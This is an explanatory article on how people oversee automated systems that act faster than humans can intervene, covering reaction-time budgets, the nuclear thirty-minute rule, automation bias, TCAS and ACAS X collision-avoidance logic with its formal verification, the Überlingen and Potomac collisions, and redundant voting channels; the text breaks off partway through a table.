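# Human oversight of automated decisions that happen too fast for human intervention

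## Why some automated decisions cannot wait for a person

Human oversight of an automated system consists of the arrangements through which people direct the system and answer for the results. Often a person can review a proposed decision before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or a caseworker reads a benefits assessment. But a nuclear reactor's protection system, an airliner's collision-avoidance equipment, a car's emergency brake and a trading firm's order software may all have to act before a person could notice a problem, decide what to do and respond.

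People still oversee such systems, but they do most of the work before and after the decisions. Engineers, managers and regulators write rules and limits, install spare equipment, and choose a safe condition for the system to fall back on. Afterwards, they study the records. Nuclear power, aviation and finance have used these methods for decades, and their accident reports show where the methods fail.

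### The time budget

Whether a person can step in depends on a sum. Someone or something must sense the first sign of trouble, recognise what it means, choose a response and carry it out. The physical world then takes its own time to change: brakes slow a car over several seconds, and control rods need time to drop into a reactor core. All of this must finish before the hazard does its damage:

*t*(sense) + *t*(recognise) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(effect) < *t*(harm)

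The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. If a person can respond within that time, with some to spare, the designer can give the task to a person. Otherwise the designer has to automate the response, slow the process down or find a way to detect the hazard sooner.

Take a car that travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) under automatic control, with a stationary obstacle in its lane 100 metres ahead. Assume that hard braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 900/16, or about 56 metres. Braking must therefore begin within the next 44 metres, which the car covers in about 1.5 seconds. That is the time budget. (Driving researchers often use the same term for the time to the collision itself, here 3.3 seconds, which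 is more generous because it includes the braking.)

The average driver who has to take back control from an automated car can be too slow to avoid a crash. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of such drivers and found an average of 2.72 seconds between the warning or visible hazard and the driver's first intervention. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 82 metres in that time. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, full braking over the remaining 18 metres still leaves the car travelling at almost 25 metres per second when it hits. An automatic brake that needs 0.2 seconds to detect the obstacle and respond would start after 6 metres and stop the car with 38 metres to spare.

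Now suppose the car's sensors detect the obstacle at 200 metres. The time budget grows to 4.8 seconds, and the average driver can stop in time. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time in this way, with longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles, over further refining the warning signal.

### How fast people and machines respond

To take over from an automated system, a driver has to perceive the warning, make sense of the traffic, choose between braking and steering, and move hands and feet back to the controls. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, average takeover times across 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Participants in one experiment they cite took 0.87 seconds on average when they only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, while people who received a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds.

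Much of this spread reflects how much time people had. Drivers with a long time budget took 1.35 seconds longer than drivers with a short one, because people who are not in a hurry check their mirrors and settle into the seat first. In urgent situations the average fell to 2.25 seconds, which is still too slow for the obstacle at 100 metres. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds in direct comparisons with having free hands. Drivers were about 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual warning, although few studies made that comparison.

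These averages are a poor guide to safety, as Zhang and colleagues stress. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages look too good partly because they left out participants who never responded. Most of the studies also tested the same people repeatedly, which lowered the averages because drivers were about a second faster the second time. Simulators may have had the opposite effect. Nearly all the experiments used them, and some participants may see little reason to rush when they face no real danger. Fast responses can also be bad ones, and several studies found that drivers braked or steered harshly when time was short. In an earlier review, Radlmayr and Bengler judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and in a later one, Walch and colleagues considered 10 seconds adequate. A designer who must assume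 a human response time can easily choose one that is too optimistic, as happened with the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX.

In electronic share trading, firms can beat each other by microseconds (millionths of a second). Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, studied the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large British companies during nine weeks of autumn 2015. They looked for races, in which several firms tried at practically the same moment to trade at an out-of-date price or to withdraw it. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds; the median gap was 46 microseconds and the mean 79. The fastest reaction they observed to an exchange message took 29 microseconds, so a computer at that speed could react 30,000 times in the time a driver takes to brake for a red stop sign.

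The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 of these races a day, roughly one a minute. Together they took up only 0.043 seconds of the trading day, but about a fifth of all trades in those shares took place during them. The data are eleven years old, and the authors noted in 2021 that firms had begun to measure some of their speed advantages in nanoseconds.

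Losing a race to another trader costs a firm very little. The danger in fast trading is a faulty program that sends thousands of bad orders, as one did at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. Nobody can review a single order that leaves within microseconds, but the total loss builds up over seconds or minutes, and a person or a preset limit may be able to stop it partway. When a firm claims that its staff supervise its algorithms, it matters a good deal whether it means that they check each order or that they can stop a growing loss.

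### The thirty-minute rule in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have made the difference between human and machine response the basis of a design rule. When engineers analyse a fault, they must show that the plant would stay safe even if the operators did nothing useful for the first half hour.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that "safety systems should be initiated automatically" for fast-acting faults, which it describes as typically those of less than 30 minutes. According to a supporting paragraph, "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after initiation begins. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on safety analysis gives similar example values of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant.

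ONR measures time from the moment the control room equipment indicates to operators that a safety system is needed. Analysts then estimate how long the operators need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. They may count manual action only from the end of that period or from the thirty-minute mark, whichever is later. They must also show that the operators will finish before it is too late for the safety system to start and bring the plant to a safe condition. Suppose operators need 12 minutes to understand a fault and 5 minutes to act. They would probably finish after 17 minutes, but the analysis counts them as finishing after 35. If the safety system has to be running by minute 25, it must start automatically.

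ONR's thirty-minute figure is a convention, chosen to make designers install protection that is big enough to work alone for a while. It rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face a large number of alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR states that the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long people need, since any such estimate would depend on the particular fault and plant. It is therefore not evidence that people need half an hour to respond.

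The rule applies only to design basis faults, which are those the plant's design must be able to withstand. In probabilistic studies, which estimate how likely accidents are, analysts instead use their best estimate of human response times. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks, and gives the example of a crane driver who is already at the controls and only ever has to stop the crane. Operators of existing plants that do not meet the rule can argue their case individually, but they must show why automation is not reasonably practicable.

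During the half hour, operators may start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed. The design should prevent them from switching off a safety system that is working correctly while the protection signal still requires it, so they can override the automation only to increase protection.

ONR is now revising the principles behind this guidance. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation closed on 18 September 2026 and the final text should appear in December. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the general aim of minimising the need for people to intervene quickly. Under the draft, designers should also allow for the time and information people monitoring automation need to understand a situation when they have to take over.

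### Why watching does not solve the problem

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic objection to having a person watch a system constantly so that they can act quickly. Designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator cannot follow the computer's workings in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Designers also tend to leave people the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest.

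Bainbridge connected this to two well-known human weaknesses. People cannot pay attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens, a decline that psychologists study in research on vigilance. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has mostly watched for years may be out of practice when the automation fails and the situation is likely to be difficult. Airlines counter this by having pilots sometimes fly by hand and by training them in how each automatic mode can fail, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. Such practice helps in an emergency that unfolds over minutes, but it cannot make a pilot respond in milliseconds.

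The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gathered newer evidence in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, was watching a television programme on her phone. American accident investigators blamed her distraction but also criticised Uber for a design that did too little to keep a driver attentive.

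Attentive people also make mistakes, because they come to trust a system that is usually right and accept its output too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell markedly, even among experienced radiologists. A 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments found a similar drop when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation. The Straits Times column describes a test at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

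The medical studies concern decisions that people could take their time over, so they do not measure what happens when people have only one or two seconds. They do show that having more time does not eliminate automation bias. Time pressure probably makes the bias worse. EDPS cites a 2017 paper in which Cummings concludes that it can grow in time-critical work such as aviation. The Volvo result is the closest to the fast case and is consistent with this, but it comes from a single test, reported second-hand in a newspaper.

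EDPS presents its cases as a list of mistaken assumptions that organisations make when they rely on human oversight. Organisations assume that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person when something unusual happens, although many systems cannot detect when they are in a situation they were not designed to handle. They also assume that the people overseeing the system have the authority and suitable controls to overrule it, and know when to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, job-centre advisers in Poland had the formal power to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but heavy workloads, poor training and, in some offices, discouragement from managers kept them from using it.

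EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, names four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. Good management can supply authority and suitable intentions however fast the system acts, but a means to intervene and information about the decision are useless if they reach the person after the action has taken effect. EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still prevent the harm, and it adds that operators need enough time to react. Adequate staffing can give them that time for a benefits decision, but not for an emergency brake or a share order, where oversight has to rely on what people do before and after the system acts.

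### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Three common labels describe how much control a person has over an automated action. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can stop or change the action. A person is *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can intervene before the effect occurs.

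The time budget decides which of these labels is accurate, and it differs from one action to the next, though people often apply the labels to whole systems or jobs. The driver in the earlier example is on the loop when the obstacle comes into view at 200 metres, but in practice out of the loop when it comes into view at 100 metres. A trader may likewise be on the loop for the total position a program builds over an afternoon, but out of the loop for every order in it. Requiring the driver to approve each emergency stop would formally put them in the loop, but it would make the brake useless.

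### Oversight before, during and after the action

If nobody can intervene in an action, people can still control it by deciding in advance how the system will behave, building in automatic checks that work at the system's speed, and reviewing the outcome. An automatic emergency brake can illustrate most of the terms engineers use for these controls.

**Before the action**, the designers define a *design envelope*, the conditions for which they have specified and analysed the system and shown that it behaves acceptably. For the brake, this might include dry and wet roads up to a certain speed but exclude thick snow. They also choose a *set point*, the measured value that triggers an automatic action, such as a predicted collision within 1.5 seconds. An earlier set point leaves more room to stop but causes more *false trips*, protective actions when no hazard is present, and a false trip on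 a motorway can itself cause a crash. An accountable person may also set *delegated limits*, bounds within which the machine may act without asking, such as the largest order a trading program may send. The developers then support their choices with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A safety case is harder to make when the system contains a *learned component*, such as an image recogniser, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules.

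**During the action**, other automated components check the system. When several sensors measure the same thing, *voting* compares their outputs and uses the majority or middle value. Voting protects against one faulty sensor but can fail when a single cause, such as low sun shining into every camera, disables several supposedly independent sensors together, which is called a *common-cause failure*. A *run-time monitor* is a separate component that checks a controller's behaviour during operation and can block, change or replace its commands. A *kill switch*, triggered by a person or an automatic rule, stops a system's output at once. Stock exchanges also use the *trading halt*, which temporarily stops trading in one instrument or a whole market under a preset rule.

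Stopping a system is useful only if it is safe once stopped. Engineers use the term *fallback state* for the condition a system enters when it can no longer perform its normal function. An industrial press can be *fail-safe*, meaning that it stops in a harmless state after a fault. An aircraft's flight controls cannot stop in mid-air, so they must be *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep working despite a fault.

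**After the action**, people examine what happened and change the rules, the equipment or the permission to operate. This cannot undo the harm, but it can prevent a repetition if the system kept a detailed enough record. Ordinary market data show only the orders that changed the order book. Aquilina and colleagues could find the trading races because the London exchange had also recorded the failed attempts, with times accurate to a millionth of a second.

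## Rules written in advance: reactor trips and collision avoidance

A reactor trip is an automatic emergency shutdown in which control rods drop into a nuclear reactor's core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers chose the conditions that trigger it years earlier, and anyone judging their decision has to examine the parts of their rule. Airliners use similar rules to avoid collisions, but a pilot carries out the manoeuvre.

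### The parts of a protective rule

One kind of rule shuts a reactor down when its power rises too high. Detectors around the core count neutrons, and electronics use the count to calculate the *measured quantity*, power as a percentage of the normal full level. The raw signal jitters, so a *filter* smooths it, for instance by averaging over the last half second. The electronics then compare the smoothed value with the set point. Many rules also require the value to stay above the set point for a fraction of a second, the *required duration*, so that a single electrical spike cannot shut the plant down. Reactors normally have several such channels and combine their results by voting.

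In many designs, the *action* is to cut the current to the electromagnets or clamps that hold up the control rods, which then fall under their own weight. An electrical power failure has the same effect, so this part of the system is fail-safe. The action then *latches*, so it runs to completion even if the measured reactor power drops back below the set point a moment later. Without a latch, the protection could switch on and off while the reactor power hovered around the set point. Finally, an operator has to *reset* the system deliberately after finding out why it tripped, and can take as long as that requires.

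### From the safety limit to the set point

Suppose safety analysis shows that the fuel stays undamaged as long as power never exceeds 120 per cent of its normal full level. This is the analytical limit. The set point has to be lower, because instruments have errors and the rods take time to work:

set point = analytical limit − measurement error − (rate of rise × response delay)

Assume that the instruments may read up to 3 percentage points too low. The fastest fault in the analysis raises power by 4 points per second, and 1.5 seconds pass between the moment the reading crosses the set point and the moment the rods start to bring power down. Power rises by another 6 points in that time. The set point is therefore 120 − 3 − 6 = 111 per cent. In the worst case, true power is already at 114 when the instruments read 111, and it peaks at exactly 120. (Many plants allow for the delay when they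 calculate the analytical limit, which leaves only the measurement error to subtract.)

The 3-point error usually has several sources. If the sensor contributes 2 points, calibration drift 2 and the electronics 1, the errors add up to 5. Engineers often treat them as independent and instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The smaller figure is reasonable only if the errors are independent. If heat in the instrument room pushes them all in the same direction, the margin is too small.

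A slower filter or a longer required duration prevents some false trips, but it also adds delay. In this example, one extra second of delay would require lowering the set point from 111 to 107. If power sometimes touches 106 in normal operation, the change may cause more false trips than it prevents. The calculation holds only for faults no faster than the one analysed. A fault that raised power by 8 points per second would carry the reactor to 126 per cent before the rods took effect, even if every component worked perfectly.

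### How many false trips are worth one missed hazard

To weigh false trips against missed hazards, let *F* be the cost of a false trip, *M* the cost of a missed hazard and *p* the probability, given the measurements, that the hazard is real. Staying passive costs *p* × *M* on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false trip, the system should trip once the chance of danger reaches 1 per cent. Of the trips made at exactly that threshold, 99 in 100 are false, even though the designer has made no mistake.

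When a hazard is rare, most alarms can be false even if the alarm system is accurate. Suppose one aircraft encounter in 1,000 is truly dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 99 per cent of the dangerous encounters and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In 100,000 encounters, it sounds 99 times correctly and 999 times falsely. Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real, but a pilot who hears one should still obey it because that is a high chance of real danger.

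Real mid-air collisions are far rarer. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours. At that rate, an alarm that sounded wrongly only once in 100,000 hours would give a thousand false alarms for each collision. The rate is low partly because aircraft already carry collision alarms, but even if collisions were ten times as common without them, there would be a hundred false alarms for each one.

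The formula is too simple because it treats *F* as fixed and assumes a justified trip does no harm. A reactor trip strains the plant, and a needless avoidance manoeuvre can send an aircraft towards other traffic. People also stop responding promptly to an alarm that is usually wrong, so false trips eventually cause missed hazards. Stock exchanges face a similar choice when they set price bands, the limits beyond which they refuse trades.

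### TCAS: rules written by hand

A collision over San Diego in 1978 killed 144 people, and another over Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 82. These accidents persuaded the US Congress to require airliners to carry a collision avoidance system. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry this system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how it works.

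TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and height. It extends both flight paths as straight lines and calculates how soon the aircraft will be closest and by how much they will miss. If another aircraft is a potential threat, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*, announced as "Traffic, Traffic", so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the time and the miss distance both become too small, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, but never to turn.

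To choose the instruction, called a resolution advisory, TCAS simulates a climb and a descent. In both simulations, the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity. TCAS picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough separation. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory as the encounter develops, whereas a reactor trip stays in effect once triggered.

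The rule therefore assumes a certain pilot reaction time. Suppose a crew in level flight is told, 20 seconds before the closest approach, to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft gains about 335 feet by the closest approach if the pilot responds as in the simulation, but only about 210 feet if the pilot takes 10 seconds to react. Some military aircraft automatically steer away from the ground when the pilot fails to, but TCAS cannot control the aircraft and depends on the crew to follow its instructions.

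Engineers refined these rules for decades, adding exceptions for sensor noise, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a project report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the result includes "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". This is a serious weakness in a system that people oversee mainly by writing its rules, because an engineer who does not know why a rule exists cannot tell when it is no longer needed.

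### ACAS X: rules computed from a model and a list of costs

The FAA's intended replacement is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its designers wrote a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots behave and assigned a penalty to each outcome they wanted to avoid. They then had a computer work out the best advice for every situation, rather than writing rules themselves for when to climb or descend.

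The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with uncertain results. Each *state* describes an encounter at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. The *actions* are the possible advisories, including none. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every state that could follow a second later. A near collision carries a very large penalty and an advisory a small one, with additional penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

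The computer solves the problem backwards, by a method called dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of closest approach, where it knows the cost of every state, and works back one step at a time:

*J*ₖ(*s*) = the minimum over actions *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ]

Here *J*ₖ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* steps left, *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of the action, and the sum averages over the states *s*′ that may come next.

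Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 and an advisory a penalty of 1. In one state, silence leads to a collision 40 per cent of the time, and an instruction to climb reduces this to 10 per cent. The average penalty is 40 for silence and 1 + 10 = 11 for the climb, so the computer enters "climb" in the table, with a penalty of 11. In an earlier state, silence leads to that one 5 per cent of the time and otherwise to safety. The average penalty for silence there is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, which is less than the penalty for any advisory, so the computer enters "no advisory". It has in effect worked out a separate false-trip threshold for each state, allowing for the chance to act later.

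Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that a model with up to 10 million states took about 10 minutes to solve on an ordinary desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state and its uncertainty once a second and looks up the action in a table. In a simplified version that the researchers plotted, the table gives no alert in the last 5 seconds before a possible collision between two level aircraft. The likely reason is that the pilot could not respond in time, so an alert would have a drawback but no benefit.

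With this method, engineers can change the system's behaviour by altering the model or the costs and computing a new table, without rewriting the code. People now make the important decisions when they set the costs. The overview *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* leaves the objectives to "system experts and operational users", who must decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept for each collision avoided.

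The available results favour the new method. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites FAA studies of the airliner version, ACAS Xa. In simulations based on real encounters, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and cut alerts by 65 per cent. These figures come from the FAA, which sponsored the system, and there is no airline experience to compare them with.

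### What formal verification proved

A simulation tests only the encounters that someone puts into it. In formal verification, researchers instead prove mathematically that a model can never reach a bad state. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to ACAS X with FAA funding. The bad state was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

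The ACAS X table was too large to verify directly, so the researchers first worked out which positions of the other aircraft are safe when a pilot is told to climb. They traced the path of a pilot who accelerates as gently as allowed and stops accelerating at the minimum climb rate. Every other compliant path lies above this one. The other aircraft is safe if, at every future moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below that path. The researchers then proved, with a computer checking each step, that no near collision can occur if every advisory meets this condition when ACAS X issues it.

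The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the pilot complies within a set delay. It does not establish whether the real table meets the condition, so Jeannin and colleagues checked version 13 of the table, which had 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. They counted a case as a counterexample if the table's advice broke the condition and another advisory would have satisfied it.

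The researchers found about 15 billion counterexamples among the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory yet in force. Many were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. They therefore proved a second theorem, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14 per cent of the table. No available advisory met the proven condition in another 11 to 14 billion states. These counts do not measure risk in the air, since airliners may almost never enter some of the states.

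The number of counterexamples depended heavily on the pilot's assumed behavior. With a delay of 5 seconds before the pilot followed the first advisory and 7 seconds before a correction, there were 32 million counterexamples if the pilot held a steady vertical speed during the delay, and 899 million if the pilot might accelerate up or down at up to half the acceleration of gravity.

A cautious instruction can create the danger, as one counterexample shows. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another is 600 feet above it, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, they reach the same height well before then and are about 560 feet apart vertically when they pass. But the table advises the climbing pilot "Do Not Climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft ends up about 30 feet below the other as they pass.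 A later advisory might still prevent this. The ACAS X team had found the same fault in simulations and was correcting it.

The check covered only the listed states, not the values that ACAS X calculates between them, and it assumed perfect sensors. The conditions are stricter than necessary in places, so some counterexamples are not dangerous. Jeannin and colleagues passed the problem cases to the designers, who could use them as difficult test encounters.

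Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre, even unhelpfully. It proves that a safe response exists under stated conditions, including that the other aircraft cannot out-manoeuvre the one receiving the advice. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes a way to derive the safe region automatically. But *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the ACAS X theorem, still lists the pilot's reaction time among the assumptions behind such proofs, and none of the proofs covers a pilot who does the opposite of the advice.

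### Überlingen, 2002: two instructions at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, and a single air traffic controller in Zurich was handling them. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the recorders.

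| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "Climb, climb"; pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS: "Descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
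| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "Increase climb"; descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the first resolution advisory, far more than the 5 seconds that TCAS allows for a pilot to react. They spent part of that time discussing which instruction to follow. The copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his order, and the pilot pushed forward again.

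The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed the air navigation company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. It found the rules for pilots on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the BFU explained that the only procedure TCAS allows after a resolution advisory is to follow it. The designers had relied on that procedure, but the authorities and airlines had not made it clear to everyone who had to carry it out.

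Even the crew that obeyed did not behave like the simulated pilot. The Boeing's pilot reacted in about 2 seconds but pushed the nose down gently, accelerating downward at roughly a tenth of gravity. The aircraft took about 14 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, compared with the 8 or so that the TCAS calculation allows.

Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the Tupolev was descending and telling the Boeing to climb. The logic in use did not allow this reversal, and engineers later changed it. The argument is plausible, though the reversal would have had to come early enough for the Boeing's crew to stop their descent. ACAS X deals with the problem more generally, because its model includes some probability that pilots will not respond as instructed.

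### Washington, 2025: too low for advice

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet preparing to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The collision happened about 278 feet above sea level. TCAS on the jet worked as designed and gave a traffic advisory. It did not instruct the crew to climb, because it blocks all resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. According to the NTSB, the jet's crew did not see the helicopter until about a second before impact.

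The designers set the 900-foot limit because early versions of TCAS wrongly identified aircraft waiting on the ground as threats and issued instructions to arriving pilots to avoid them. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these false alarms can be filtered out, but the NTSB notes that "the inhibit altitudes were never adjusted."

With ACAS Xa in its existing form, the jet's crew would have received a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier. The NTSB also had the encounter simulated with ACAS Xa modified to give resolution advisories at lower heights. In that simulation, the crew received an instruction to manoeuvre, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90 per cent. This is strong evidence, but only about one encounter. Before regulators can choose a new height, they need to know how many false advisories a lower limit would cause in ordinary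 landings, the *F* side of the calculation, because a sudden manoeuvre close to the ground is itself dangerous.

The helicopter had no built-in collision alarm. Its pilots carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army crews did not usually watch their tablets on low flights, and the pilots' helmets could not relay the warning sound. The NTSB put the main blame on the FAA, for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and failing to review it, and on an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It listed the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor.

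The NTSB made 50 new recommendations. According to Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, equipment that receives the satellite-based positions other aircraft broadcast is at the top of the list. The pilots' union ALPA notes in *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) that the list also includes upgrades to existing TCAS units.

No airline was flying with ACAS Xa when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. The technical standard for ACAS Xa had been ready since 2018, but Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify in Europe, and European regulators recognised it only in March 2025. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but it does not require airlines to switch, and manufacturers may keep building the existing models as long as they can get the parts.

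## Redundancy, voting and shared failures

Reactor trips and collision alarms depend on sensors, computers and wiring, any of which can break. If a part breaks in a system that has to act within a second, nobody has time to find the fault and switch to a spare. Engineers therefore install several channels, each a complete chain from sensor to output, and decide in advance how the system will compare their outputs and what it will do when they differ.

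### Two channels that check each other

Comparing two channels can show that there is a fault, but not which channel has it. Suppose one channel calculates that an aircraft's elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down, should move by 2 degrees, and the other calculates 9. At least one is wrong, and because the comparison doesn't show which, the usual rule is to disconnect both. This works for a simple autopilot because the pilots can fly by hand.

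An airliner's flight controls cannot simply disconnect. In the Airbus A320, the computers between the pilot's stick and the elevators each contain two channels. The *command* channel calculates the movement and drives the elevator, while the *monitor* channel repeats the calculation separately and compares the results. If the results differ by too much for too long, another computer takes over from that one. Elevator Aileron Computer 2 (ELAC 2) normally moves the elevators, with ELAC 1 in reserve. If both fail, computers of a different design can take over, and after further failures the aircraft switches to simpler control modes.

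Engineers have to choose how much disagreement between channels to allow, and for how long. Two healthy channels rarely agree exactly, because they read separate sensors at slightly different moments, so a strict comparison would disconnect working computers. A lenient comparison lets wrong commands through. If a faulty channel drives an aircraft's elevator at 30 degrees per second and the monitor waits 0.2 seconds before disconnecting the channel, the elevator moves 6 degrees in that time.

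### Voting among three or four

A third channel lets the system outvote a faulty one and carry on. Let *r* be the probability that one channel works throughout a flight, and assume that the channels fail independently. All three work with probability *r*³. Exactly two work with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), since any of the three may be the one that fails. The probability that a majority works is the sum:

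*R* = *r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³

If each channel has a 1 per cent chance of failing, *r* is 0.99 and *R* is about 0.9997. The voted system fails about 0.03 per cent of the time, about 34 times less often than a single channel. The formula leaves out the voter, which must also be very reliable.

Voting helps only while *r*, the probability that a given channel is still working, is above one half. If channels fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, a three-channel system lasts on average five-sixths as long as a single channel, because it fails when a second channel does. Voting is useful over short periods, such as a flight after which mechanics can replace a failed unit.

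Voting also protects against errors that leave no permanent damage. At cruising altitude, a cosmic ray or neutron can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these, but it does not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes redundancy as the main defence in aircraft, since a particle strike disturbs one channel and the others outvote it. Programmers can also add a defence inside each computer. For the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted, so the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

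In a protective system such as a reactor trip, the voting rule also affects the balance between missed hazards and false trips. Suppose each channel has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real hazard and a 1 per cent chance of giving a false signal when there is none. If the channels are independent, those chances combine as follows.

| Channels that must signal danger | Chance of missing a hazard | Chance of a false trip |
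|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
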